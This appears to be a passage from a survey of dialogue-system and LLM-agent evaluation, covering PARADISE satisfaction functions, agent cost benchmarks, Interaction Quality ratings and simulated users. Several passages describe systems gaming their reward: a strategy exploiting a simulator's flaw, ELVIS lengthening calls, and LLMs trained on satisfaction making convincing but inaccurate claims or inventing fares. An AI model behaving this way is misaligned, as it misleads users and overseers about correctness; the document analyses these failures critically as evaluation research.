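A smaller experiment gave a much better fit. Litman and Pan's *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports a test of TOOT, a telephone system for US train timetables. Twenty AT&T summer employees each carried out four tasks, for a total of 80 conversations. Half the participants could say "change strategy" during a call and choose, for example, explicit confirmation instead of none. They succeeded in 80% of their tasks, compared with 55% for those who could not switch, and were more satisfied. The fitted function explained 55% of the variance in satisfaction. Speech recognition had the largest weight and elapsed time the smallest, which led Litman and Pan to question the common assumption that efficiency is central to performance.

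The better fit is probably weak evidence that the function itself is better. TOOT was one system with similar users and tasks, so there were fewer unmeasured differences between calls. The procedure also selects the best predictors from about ten candidates, and with only eighty conversations from twenty people, some will fit well by chance.

Researchers at AT&T also used a performance function to improve ELVIS, a system that read out email over the telephone. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* describes how ELVIS learned its dialogue strategy by trial and error, with the predicted satisfaction of each call as the reward. When six new users tried the learned strategy, average satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7, a barely significant increase, and average call length rose from 312 to 369 seconds. The function had no term for time, so nothing in the reward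 discouraged longer calls.

The table compares the four functions. A positive coefficient means that satisfaction rises with the measure.

| System | Success | Recognition | Time | Other measures | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS | 0.27 | 0.54 | – | rejected utterances 0.15, interruptions −0.09 | 39% |
| TOOT | 0.33 | 0.45 | −0.14 | – | 55% |
| Communicator 2000 | 0.43 | 0.21 | −0.15 | length of system turns 0.14 | 38% |
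| Communicator 2001 | 0.32 | −0.17 (errors) | −0.44 | system words per turn 0.41, two others | 27% |

Success matters in all four. On time they disagree, and time was exactly what the railway needed to know about.

The experiments suggest that the best confirmation strategy depends on how often the system misunderstands. Litman and Pan predicted that implicit confirmation would beat explicit confirmation in TOOT, because calls would get shorter while recognition and success stayed the same. At CSELT, however, success had been more than 26 points lower with implicit confirmation, using a recogniser that got only about half the words right. In the 2000 Communicator data, Walker, Passonneau and Boland found that more explicit confirmation went with higher satisfaction. Those systems mostly collected the details of a trip and asked for one confirmation before searching the database, rather than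 confirming each item separately. An LLM agent can similarly list everything it is about to change and ask for one confirmation.

### What agent evaluations record

An agent's log contains more possible costs than a telephone call did, and recent evaluations record different ones:

- Turns. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, count the messages that programmers send to a coding agent, with a median of 10 per session.
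- Questions to the user. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of users with different personalities, examined 609 questions from agents. Only 24% asked about a requirement that the user had left out.
- Tool calls and tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) logs both for each task.
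- Time. *OptAgent* (2026), on agents that help to run buildings, records planning time separately from the time that tools take to execute.
- Money. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, *AstaBench* (2025) and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) all report it in dollars.
- Corrections by the user. These are the counterpart of repairs. They are harder to log than the rest, since a program has to recognise that a message objects to something the agent did. The closest measure in these evaluations is one that Chen, Malhotra and colleagues use, which flags sessions in which the agent did not follow an instruction.

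Agent evaluations still report cost inconsistently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found in 2025 that evaluations rarely stated what their agents cost. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that standard reports still omit time and price. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for command-line agents, lacks detailed costs for each run.

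Money is the most useful of these measures for comparing models, because token counts are not comparable across models and token prices differ widely. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends reporting dollars per attempt and dollars per verified success. The second figure matters because an agent that is cheap per attempt but usually fails may be expensive per completed task.

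*CRM-Agent-Bench*, which has 555 tasks in simulated business software, shows how little price and success can have to do with each other:

| Model | Tasks passed | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 464 | 83.6% | $16.12 | 3.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 5 | 459 | 82.7% | $191.00 | 42 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 448 | 80.7% | $4.77 | 1.1 cents |

Choosing between the first two requires no weight, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is both cheaper and more successful. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* generalises this comparison by plotting success against cost and marking the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Among the priced models in the top ten of *CRM-Agent-Bench*, only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are on the frontier.

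However, the frontier doesn't show which of two systems on it is better, which is the question PARADISE was designed to answer. Both CSELT systems would be on it, one for its success and the other for its speed. To choose between two agents on the frontier, someone still has to decide how much a success is worth.

When the cost is in dollars, a company can often decide without a survey whether more completed tasks are worth the extra cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 16 more tasks than GPT-5.6 Luna for an extra $11.35, or 71 cents per additional success. Gemini is the better choice if a failed task costs the company more than 71 cents, as it surely does when an employee has to finish the job.

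But these dollar amounts cover only the company's bill, while the older dialogue costs measured the user's effort. An agent that asks five unnecessary questions may add a fraction of a cent to the bill but take several minutes of the customer's time. A company still needs to know how users weigh these dialogue costs, and fitting a PARADISE-style function remains a reasonable way to find out, provided its premises hold.

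### Linearity

In a linear function, the thirtieth repair lowers the score as much as the first. Walker, Passonneau and Boland found signs that this was too simple. Tree models, which split conversations into groups at thresholds and can treat each group differently, fitted the 2000 Communicator data better than the linear function did. Nobody had yet tested them on new conversations.

An agent's questions are a clear case where linearity fails. Asking which of a customer's two credit cards to charge prevents an error, but asking again only annoys the customer. A single weight on the number of questions averages these two effects. Evaluators would do better to count necessary and unnecessary questions separately, which *PersonaCUABench* makes possible by checking what each question was about.

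Deadlines are another, since a link that expires in a minute is useless to an agent that reaches it a second late. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* proposes measuring the agent's slack in such cases. If the agent has *R* chances to act before the opportunity disappears and acts correctly on chance *r*, its slack is (*R* − *r* + 1)/*R*. With five chances, acting on the second gives 0.8 and acting on the last gives 0.2. Missing all five, even narrowly, gives 0.

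### Additivity

PARADISE also assumes that success and cost contribute separately to performance, so doing better on one can always make up for doing worse on the other. Walker and colleagues adopted this assumption because the measures appeared to be independent in that sense, but they acknowledged that later data might require interaction terms.

The function fitted in PARADISE's own example would give about 0.85 to a call that gets two of the four slots right, for a kappa of 0.46, and needs no repairs. It would give about 0.20 to a call that gets everything right after 20 repairs. The function therefore ranks a smooth call that puts the traveller on the wrong train above a laborious one that finds the right train. Every failed call among the sixteen invented users contained at least 18 repairs, so the regression had no data on how users would rate a smooth failure.

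Failed conversations with telephone systems usually took users a lot of effort, because misrecognition caused both the repairs and the failure. LLM agents write fluently whether or not they have understood the user, so they fail quickly and pleasantly often enough to matter. The simplest remedy is to fit dialogue costs only on successful conversations and report the success rate separately. This also prevents speed from compensating for harm, as it could in a weighted sum.

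### Independence of the predictors

Regression can't reliably separate the effects of measures that rise and fall together. In the invented data, the correlation between utterances and repairs is 0.91. Litman and Pan cite advice to drop redundant predictors when correlations exceed 0.70, and Walker and colleagues dropped utterances as a predictor.

Repairs could just as well have been dropped instead of utterances. Fitting the same sixteen users with kappa and utterances gives weights of 0.23 and 0.81 and still explains 87% of the variance. Agent B still wins by almost the same margin, but the weight on kappa, the measure of success, falls from 0.40 to 0.23. The ranking of the systems is therefore fairly safe, but the weights depend on which of two nearly interchangeable measures the evaluator keeps. This matters a good deal to a designer, who would focus on preventing misunderstandings if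 guided by the first function and on making the agent say less if guided by the second.

The 2000 Communicator data show the same effect in real calls. When Walker, Passonneau and Boland added measures of what the systems were doing in each turn, such as asking for a date or stating a price, the coefficient for duration went from −0.15 to −0.31. They explain that several of the new measures recorded how far the caller had got. Once the function accounted for progress, the negative effect of duration appeared larger.

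Cost measures are even more correlated in agent logs. Dollar cost is usually the token count multiplied by a price, and both dollar cost and token count grow with the number of tool calls and the number of turns. If an evaluator puts all four measures into one regression, the weights will mean very little. It would be safer to choose one measure of the user's effort and one of the company's expense.

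### Stability across tasks and users

The last premise is that weights from one test hold in the next. If they do, an evaluator could predict satisfaction from logs alone and stop running surveys. Walker and colleagues raised this possibility in 1997, but warned against applying a performance function to other systems or tasks until many experiments had shown which factors generalise.

The Communicator programme provided one such experiment. The domain, the survey and most of the participating institutions stayed the same between 2000 and 2001. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002) report in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* that the same four factors were the most important in both years. Their coefficients changed, however, with duration going from −0.15 to −0.44 and completion from 0.43 to 0.32. A railway would have favoured the more successful system using the 2000 function, but might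 have favoured the faster one using the 2001 function.

Part of the shift may come from the z-scores. A weight shows how much satisfaction changes per standard deviation, which is calculated separately for each test. The 2001 evaluation mixed simple trips with very complex ones, so call lengths probably varied more. Duration would then get a larger weight even if callers disliked each extra minute as much as before. Using z-scores also means that scores from different tests are not comparable, because the average call in each test scores zero however good or bad the systems are.

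A stricter check is to fit a function on one system and use it to predict satisfaction with another. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) concluded that their models "generalize well across the two systems" they studied. Deriu and colleagues list results from experiments on three AT&T systems, including ANNIE, which handled voice dialling and messages:

| Function fitted on | Tested on | Variance explained in the test |
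|---|---|---|
| 90% of all calls | the other 10% | 50% |
| ELVIS | TOOT | 55% |
| ELVIS | ANNIE | 36% |
| novices | experienced ANNIE users | 4% |

Performance functions transferred fairly well between systems, but the one fitted on novices did not work for experienced users. Presumably people who know a system well care about different things or run into different problems. This is a problem for agent evaluation, because users keep gaining experience and the agents keep changing.

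Chen, Malhotra and colleagues use a method that doesn't need stable weights. They collected more than 36,000 sessions in which about 15,000 people used a coding agent, and asked users for a rating of up to five stars each time the agent finished a piece of work. Only about 5% of sessions, 1,747 in all, received a rating. They used these to train a model that predicts satisfaction from 15 features, including the number and tone of the user's messages, the kind of task, signs of failure such as insufficient testing, and whether the user's code was uploaded at the end.

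Up to this point the method resembles PARADISE with a more flexible model, but it also uses actual ratings in every comparison. To estimate satisfaction with one version of the agent, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues start with the average of its actual ratings. They then adjust it by the difference between the model's average prediction for unrated sessions and its average prediction for rated ones. If the model overestimates satisfaction, it does so for both groups, and the error largely cancels. The model therefore only has to be informative, and using it narrowed the margin of error by about 40% on average compared with using the ratings alone.

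The correction works only if rated and unrated sessions are otherwise alike. In this study they were nearly alike, but people who left a rating had sent noticeably more messages. An airline could apply the method to its own agent, but it would have to keep asking customers for ratings and make sure it also gets them from customers who give up after two messages.

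## User satisfaction as the yardstick

Every weight in a PARADISE function comes from users' satisfaction ratings, so the function can't be better than those ratings. Walker and colleagues believed they were the first to use satisfaction in this way. They assumed that a dialogue system's main objective is to satisfy its user, which makes the user the natural judge of whether a long, reliable call is better than a short, unreliable one.

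Using satisfaction as the yardstick assumes that users know what they want, that they notice when they haven't got it, and that their survey answers add up to a meaningful total. The first two assumptions nearly held for callers to a train timetable service. A caller knew the journey started in Torino and could hear the mistake if the system said Trento. The caller couldn't tell whether the 7.10 train existed, but the timetable was presumably the most dependable part of the service.

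The first premise still holds fairly well for LLMs. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which 90 people planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with an assistant and rated 6,474 of its replies from 1 to 5. LLM judges without access to a person's history predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.21. A judge given a summary of how the same person had rated other tasks reached 0.36. An outsider's judgment therefore can't easily replace the user's own. But part of the improvement from the summary probably comes from knowing how generously each person rates, since reusing the person's rating of a similar earlier reply gave 0.33.

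The other two premises are in more trouble.

### Adding up the answers

The usual PARADISE survey has eight questions, with answers scored from 1 to 5. They cover:

- how clear the system's speech was
- how well the system understood the user
- how easily the user found the information
- whether the conversation moved at a suitable speed
- whether the user always knew what to say next
- how often replies were slow
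- whether the system behaved as expected
- whether the user would make a habit of using it

The total, from 8 to 40, is the user's satisfaction. None of the questions asks whether the information was correct.

Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, objected to this survey and others like it. Researchers had chosen the questions by what seemed right at the time, without a theory or proper testing. Nobody had satisfactorily validated the results against other measures, or reported whether the same person would give the same answers twice. They also pointed out that adding up the answers is meaningful only if every question measures the same thing.

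In a particularly damaging experiment they cite, McInnes and colleagues tested perfect, intermediate and low-accuracy versions of one telephone interface on a large sample, using a different questionnaire, and found no difference in overall ratings. Either users didn't mind the errors, or the averaging hid that they did.

To find out what makes up users' opinions of speech systems, Hone and Graham wrote 50 statements and collected 214 usable questionnaires from people who had tried one of eight systems, including car controls and telephone banking. They then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and found six groups: accuracy, likeability, mental effort, annoyance, speed, and "habitability" (whether users know what to say and what the system is doing). Together, the six groups accounted for about 65% of the variation in the answers.

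This is good evidence that users distinguish several qualities, but weaker evidence against adding them up. The form of factor analysis that Hone and Graham used forces the groups to be uncorrelated, so it can't rule out a general attitude behind all six. Unrelated qualities can also form a sensible total if someone decides how much each should count. The larger problem is that the PARADISE survey weights its items equally without justification, so a slow reply counts as much as an unwillingness to use the system again. PARADISE was supposed to spare evaluators from choosing weights, but adding up the eight items requires choosing a weight for each.

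A total satisfaction score can conceal an assistant's particular strengths and weaknesses. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues with a Virtual Assistant* (2021), programmers answered questions from the PARADISE survey about a programming assistant operated by a hidden person. They gave it about 4 out of 5 for understanding them and being understandable, but about 2.8 for pace and speed. A single total would have made the assistant look mediocre overall, when its main weakness was that it was slow. Individual programmers' averages ranged from 1.5 to 4.9, so if different people rate two systems, a difference in the totals may only reflect who the raters were. Having each person rate both systems avoids this problem.

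Researchers were slow to improve the questionnaires. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, found that most subjective measures, including those used with PARADISE, were ad hoc and rarely validated. In 2014 Hone was still calling for a joint effort to turn the questionnaire from 2000 into a validated tool.

### Two weather experiments

If satisfaction is one stable quantity, tests of similar systems should produce similar equations. *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006) reports that two Wizard-of-Oz experiments with a spoken weather service produced dissimilar equations.

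In both experiments, a hidden person did the speech understanding. This almost eliminated misrecognition, which usually dominates PARADISE equations, and kappa averaged 0.94 and 0.98. In the first experiment the wizard also chose the replies, while in the second a newly written dialogue manager chose them. Besides the full total, Hajdinjak and Mihelič predicted the sum of four questions that they thought reflected the dialogue manager's performance:

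| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 76 | 68 |
| Who chose the replies | wizard | program |
| Negative predictors | "no data available" messages (−0.61), messages steering the user to available data (−0.16) | share of checking questions (−0.35), share of abandoned requests (−0.17) |
| Positive predictors | user's belief that the task was complete (0.21) | kappa (0.35), share of replies that gave information (0.35) |
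| Variance explained | 59% | 46% |

The two equations have no predictor in common, and neither do the two for the full total.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič attribute this mainly to the change of dialogue manager. The weather source had many gaps, and the program consistently directed users to related data that did exist, so missing data no longer spoiled the conversation. Chance probably also contributed. The researchers chose predictors from 25 measures with fewer than 80 users in each experiment. Removing about 10% of the observations as outliers raised the variance explained from 39% to 59% in the first experiment and from 34% to 46% in the second. Another sample might easily have produced different minor predictors.

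The result for the "no data" messages is less likely to be due to chance. In the first experiment, they were the most significant predictor of five separate survey answers, including whether the system was easy to understand, even though gaps in a weather database can't make a voice less clear. Users who didn't get their forecast apparently marked the system down on everything, which suggests that a general attitude did influence their answers. That makes the total score easier to defend, but the individual questions less useful for finding out what to fix.

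It also means that satisfaction ratings can penalise honesty. An airline agent that truthfully says there is no refundable fare will probably get a lower rating than an agent that invents one, at least until the customer asks for a refund. The second experiment suggests that an agent can legitimately improve its rating by offering whatever is actually available.

### Rating every exchange

A survey at the end of a call doesn't show where the call went wrong, and it comes too late to fix the problem. *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction* (Schmitt, Schatz and Minker, 2011) proposed rating every exchange instead, meaning a system turn and the user's reply. The rating is called Interaction Quality. A system that could estimate it during a call could change its dialogue strategy or transfer the caller to a human operator.

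In one example, a caller to the Pittsburgh bus line wants the 28X to the airport at 7 a.m. The system keeps proposing departures at 11 p.m. and 2 a.m., and then interprets "Leaving to airport" as the place of departure. When the caller names the airport as the destination, the system accepts that too. Eventually it explains that the two stops are the same, and the caller hangs up. A designer would learn little from one low score at the end, but could use a score for each exchange to see when the call began to fail and whether it recovered.

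Three advanced students rated 4,885 exchanges from 200 such calls on a scale from 1 to 5, trying to adopt the caller's point of view. Under their guidelines, every call started at 5 and the score normally changed by no more than one point per exchange. One rule dealt with the problem from the weather experiment by not requiring raters to lower the score when the system said that a request was beyond its scope.

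Schmitt and colleagues then trained a classifier to estimate the ratings from 20 features in the system's logs, such as how many utterances the recogniser had rejected. Averaged over the five possible scores, it identified 61.6% of cases correctly, where chance would give 20%. A PARADISE-style linear function managed 45.5%, and some of its weights made no sense, such as one that lowered the predicted quality as the number of successfully recognised utterances rose. *Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2016) later reported better estimates from features that summarised the last nine exchanges instead of the last three, so the quality of an exchange seems to depend on a fairly long stretch of the preceding dialogue.

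The raters in this scheme are not the users, which makes the ratings much easier to collect, since asking callers for a score after every exchange lengthens the call and annoys them. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared the two kinds of rating using 128 laboratory calls in which 38 users had rated each exchange and experts had rated the same exchanges afterwards. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, and Ultes and colleagues recommended using experts in general. But a classifier trained on experts' ratings identified only 34% of users' scores correctly, compared with 50% for the same kind of classifier trained on users' ratings.

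Outside raters also disagree with each other. In 21% of the exchanges that Schmitt and colleagues collected, all three students gave different scores, so the final score was the median. Raters still disagree when they judge LLM agents. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of people judged whether a user would find one of two agents more satisfying or both about the same, and agreed in only 47.4% of cases.

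Interaction Quality helps designers because it shows where a conversation goes wrong and can be used during the conversation. But it doesn't help with errors that users miss. The students could have looked up the bus times, but they had to rate each call from the caller's point of view, so a confident wrong answer would probably still have scored 5. For agents, the method would be more useful if the raters also saw the tool calls and used them to judge each step.

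### Programmers who agreed with wrong answers

The premise that users notice failures is the most important one for agents, and the best recent test of it used PARADISE itself. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) hired 49 programmers, eight of them for a pilot. The programmers used GitHub Copilot, an LLM coding assistant, to decide whether a medical records program met 148 requirements drawn from HIPAA, a US law that protects health information. Many of these "non-functional requirements" (NFRs) are vague. For example, one is that the system must ensure the integrity of the health information it creates, and no simple test can determine whether it does.

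For each requirement, the assistant gave a verdict on a four-step scale from "satisfied" to "denied", its reasoning, and the place in the code that supported it. The programmers stated how far they agreed with each part, from 1 to 4. Two experts had prepared reference answers by reviewing the requirements independently and discussing their disagreements. After discarding low-quality responses, Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues had 34 conversations with 406 turns:

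| Part of the answer | Programmers' average agreement (of 4) | Match with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 3.27 | F1 0.381 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | BERTScore F1 0.520 |
| Place in the code | 3.34 | F1 0.203 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the assistant's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The programmers agreed with 91% to 94% of what the assistant told them. For a requirement about creating passwords, for example, the assistant cited a file that resets passwords, and the participant strongly agreed.

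BERTScore measures how similar two texts are, so a score of 0.520 does not mean that 52% of the reasoning was correct. The F1 for verdicts treats "weakly satisfied" in place of "satisfied" the same as any other error, although the two verdicts are close. For code locations, the reported precision (0.151) and recall (0.142) can't yield the reported F1 of 0.203 over the same items, but all three figures are low. The programmers also had nothing at stake, and a hospital's own staff might have checked more carefully.

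The gap between agreement and accuracy is very large, even with generous allowances. These people had software jobs and relevant degrees, and they had the code in front of them. An airline customer is far less likely to notice that an agent has misapplied a rule.

### Twenty-one predictors and 32 conversations

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also fitted a PARADISE function to the programmers' survey totals. It has three predictors and explains about 37% of the variance:

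Satisfaction = −0.583 N(words per response) − 0.485 N(turns that give information) + 0.422 N(proactive turns)

Task success is missing from the equation, and the paper concluded that the system's correctness did not predict satisfaction. The data can't support a conclusion that strong.

They started with 21 candidate predictors and only 32 conversations, and removed the least significant predictor at each step. With all 21 predictors, the equation explained 73% of the variance, but 21 columns of random numbers would be expected to explain about 68% in a sample of that size. The last predictor they removed was task success, with a p-value of 0.134. With so few conversations, a true correlation of 0.32 would reach significance less than half the time, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of task success.

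It's also unclear whether this variable measured correctness. Its average was 0.95, although the assistant's answers matched the experts' poorly. Its maximum was 1.80, although Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues define task success as kappa, which can't exceed 1. The missing term is therefore weak evidence that users are indifferent to correctness. The programmers' agreement with wrong answers is much stronger evidence that they often can't detect errors, and doesn't depend on the regression.

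The other predictors need similar caution. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues interpret the second as a dislike of "information-dumping", but nearly every turn gave information, and the number of such turns correlated at 0.981 with the total number of turns. Its weight could just as well mean that people dislike long conversations, as earlier PARADISE studies had often found. One conversation contained 12 of the 36 proactive turns, so the benefit of proactivity may depend heavily on a single programmer, unless that conversation was one of the two left out of the regression.

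### Why longer turns helped in 2001 and hurt in 2026

In the 2001 Communicator evaluation, satisfaction rose with the length of the system's turns, but among the programmers it fell as turns got longer, and length was the strongest predictor of their satisfaction.

Chance may explain some of the difference, but another explanation is also plausible. Long turns may have been a sign of progress in the telephone systems, though the earlier Communicator data gave that idea little support. An LLM can write at length whether or not it has made progress. The assistant's responses averaged 129 words and reached 877, and the programmers had to read them and compare them with the code.

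Both results could also fit a single curve. If people dislike replies that are too short to be useful or too long to read, a straight line fitted to satisfaction against length will slope upwards in a study of terse systems and downwards in a study of wordy ones. In either case, an evaluator can't take a weight for length from one kind of system and apply it to another.

### Using ratings without being misled

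Ratings are good evidence about what users experience directly, and logs can't replace them for judging how much effort a conversation took, whether the replies were clear, and whether users would return to the system. But ratings miss anything the user doesn't see or can't judge. The airline customer who agreed to $69 and paid $209 might have given the agent the top rating before the card statement arrived. Sending the survey a month later would catch that error, but not the false "Gold member" note, which the customer never saw. Ratings are also unreliable when the harm falls on someone else, since a customer is unlikely to complain about getting a refund that the rules forbid.

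An evaluator should therefore check whether the outcome was correct and the steps were permitted, separately from the user ratings, and then compare the results with those ratings. The evaluator should first read the conversations that failed the check but pleased the user, because users won't complain about them.

Training a system to maximise user satisfaction is riskier than only measuring satisfaction. Ultes, Miehle and Minker (2017) considered having systems learn a dialogue strategy that maximises predicted Interaction Quality, because users ultimately decide whether to use a system again. They regarded task success as a stand-in that researchers had used because it correlated with satisfaction. Training on satisfaction was fairly safe for systems like ELVIS, which learned from predicted satisfaction but could only choose among moves that engineers had written. An LLM composes its own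 claims, so if training rewards satisfaction, it can learn to make whatever claims users like to hear. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn that optimising an agent on their function would produce "a system whose inaccurate responses are more convincing" rather than a more accurate one.

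## How simulated users are built

Simulated users were first built for trial-and-error learning, which takes a great many conversations even when the task is tiny. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues counted the choices in one such task, booking a one-way flight. The task has four slots, each unknown, known or confirmed, so there are 81 possible states. In any state the system can request, confirm or ignore each slot, or hang up, which gives it 256 moves. A learner therefore faces 20,736 combinations of state and move, and the researchers trained each of their learners for 100,000 cycles. Collections of recorded conversations at the time typically held about a thousand.

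Recordings also don't show how callers would respond to moves that the recorded system never made, and a learning system needs those responses when it tries something new. Developers therefore fitted a statistical model of callers to a small set of recordings and let the learning system converse with the model for as long as necessary.

Most of these simulated users exchange dialogue acts instead of words. A dialogue act consists of a type of utterance and the slots it concerns, so "I want to go to London" becomes inform(destination = London). This way, the developer doesn't have to imitate speech or phrasing.

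### Predicting the next act from the last one

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical simulator of this kind in 1997. It uses a single set of probabilities, P(*a*ᵤ | *a*ₛ), for each user act *a*ᵤ given the system's last act *a*ₛ. A developer can estimate these by counting acts in the recordings. If callers gave a city in 80 of the 100 cases where a system asked for one, the simulated user gives a city with probability 0.8 when asked.

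This model is called a bigram model because it uses pairs of acts, and it has no memory. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the result with a simulated caller who is flying from New York and, one question later, wants to go to New York.

Later simulators added constraints. Levin and colleagues allowed only sensible replies to each system act, but their simulated users still changed their minds at random. Scheffler and Young gave the user a fixed goal, but had to map out every path a conversation could take. Pietquin made the probabilities depend on the goal and on how often the user had already supplied each fact, so that a caller who kept repeating the same city could become more likely to hang up. But Pietquin chose all the probabilities by common sense.

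### The agenda

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the design that became standard. Its simulated user has a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints, which describe what the user wants, and requests, which are the facts the user hopes to learn. The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts that the user still has to perform. New acts go on top, and the user takes its next acts from there.

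Suppose a caller wants an Italian restaurant near the museum, a request adapted from an example by Deriu and colleagues. The constraints are type = restaurant, food = Italian and near = museum, and the requests are the name and phone number. At the start, the simulator turns each constraint into an "inform" act and each request into a "request" act, and puts a goodbye at the bottom. The conversation might then go as follows, if the system mishears "Italian" as "Indian":

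| What the system has just done | Agenda, top first | Acts popped |
|---|---|---|
| Greeted the caller | inform type, inform food, inform location, request name, request phone, goodbye | inform type, inform food |
| Repeated "Indian" and asked for a price range | correct food, inform price, inform location, request name, request phone, goodbye | correct food |
| Asked whether "Italian" is right | yes, inform price, inform location, request name, request phone, goodbye | yes, inform price, inform location |
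| Offered Roma, which fits | request phone, goodbye | request phone |
| Given the phone number | goodbye | goodbye |

Each item in the system's turn triggers one push. "Indian" conflicts with a constraint, so the simulator pushes a correction. The question about price triggers an "inform" act. Since the goal had no price range, the simulator adds one, such as "moderate". The answer stays under the correction for a turn, which gives the caller a simple kind of memory. When the system offers Roma, the simulator fills in the name and deletes the request for it.

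The simulator makes three choices at random: how many acts to pop at once, which of several suitable acts to push, and whether to change the goal, for instance when the system reports that nothing matches. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) therefore objects to the common practice of calling the method rule-based. Schatzmann and colleagues set the probabilities by hand because they had no recordings to learn from. *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, by Keizer, Gasic and colleagues, later showed how to estimate them from real users.

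Schatzmann and colleagues trained a tourist-information system on 60,000 simulated conversations. Each conversation earned 20 points for success, minus one point per turn, and the average score levelled off at about 14 after roughly 25,000 conversations. Forty people then made 160 calls to the trained system, which found a suitable venue in 145 of them although it misrecognized about 30% of words. The hand-set simulator was evidently good enough to train a usable strategy. The trial included no other system for comparison, so it can't show whether a more realistic simulator would have trained a better system.

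The method requires a goal that can be expressed as slots. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) describes the method as infeasible for more complex tasks that have no explicit agenda.

### Simulated mishearing

The agenda generates the caller's correction of "Indian", but the mistake itself comes from an error model, a program that alters the simulated user's acts before they reach the system. The simplest error model has a fixed probability of replacing a value with another from the same slot's list. An error model may also delete acts or attach a confidence score like a speech recogniser's. The simulated user still wants Italian food and finds out about the error only if the system repeats the wrong value.

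Without such errors, every confirmation wastes a turn, so a system rewarded for quick success will learn never to confirm.

The same errors can be added to conversations between people. *A framework for dialogue data collection with a simulated ASR channel* (Stuttle, Williams and Young, 2004) puts a simulated speech recogniser between a user and a wizard, so that the wizard also receives recognition errors. Another approach is to fit the simulated user to the recogniser's output instead of to what callers said. The model then reproduces callers' behaviour and recognition errors together, so a tester can't raise the error rate without also changing the simulated caller.

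### Comparing simulated callers with recorded ones

In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005), Schatzmann, Georgila and Young tested three simulators using 697 conversations from the Communicator programme. They fitted each simulator to 90% of the conversations, then gave it the system turns from the rest and compared its replies with the real callers' replies.

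Precision is the share of predicted acts that the caller really performed, and recall is the share of the caller's acts that the simulator predicted. In one sample conversation, the system mistakes Boston for Oslo and asks for the destination. The caller says no and repeats the departure city. A simulator that predicted both acts and also supplied a destination would have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. The test ignored slot values, and the results were still low:

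| Simulator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| Levin | 38.0% | 31.6% |
| Pietquin | 40.2% | 33.4% |

These scores are useful for ranking simulators but are weak evidence of realism. Two real callers would often answer the same question differently, so even a perfect imitation of a caller could score well below 100%. A simulator that always gave the most common reply might score well, but it would be a poor test of how a system handles users who reply differently.

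Schatzmann and colleagues therefore also generated 150 conversations with each simulator and compared them with the recordings on length, the frequency of each kind of act, and how often and how fast callers succeeded. The recordings came from four systems, so the differences in these statistics between systems showed how much variation to expect from the system alone.

The Pietquin simulator's conversations were within two turns of real ones on average, but they varied too little in length. Simulated callers were too easy to understand. They also reached their goals more often than real callers but took longer, probably because real callers hang up when a conversation gets nowhere. They too rarely asked for things outside the system's scope, such as a window seat or rental-car insurance. Averages alone would have hidden much of this. Schatzmann and colleagues point out that a simulated user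 that always hung up after the average number of turns would match the average length perfectly.

### Training on one simulator and testing on another

Developers usually tested a learned strategy on the same simulator they had used to train it. In *Effects of the User Model*, Schatzmann and colleagues instead trained a separate strategy on each of the same three simulators and tested each strategy on all three. A strategy earned 25 points for filling a slot and another 25 for confirming it, and lost one point for each system action.

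The strategy trained on the bigram simulator scored 129.9 on that simulator. The best hand-written Communicator system had scored 108.2 with real callers, so the learned strategy looked about 20% better. The same strategy scored 62.9 on the Pietquin simulator. The strategies trained on the Levin and Pietquin simulators still did well on the bigram simulator.

The bigram strategy had learned to exploit a flaw in the bigram caller. In many states, the strategy implicitly confirmed something without asking a question, then waited. The bigram caller tends to reply to this because callers in the recordings spoke after implicit confirmations, but those turns usually contained a question as well. The Pietquin caller mostly stays silent if the confirmed value is correct, so the strategy kept confirming, which added turns to the dialogue.

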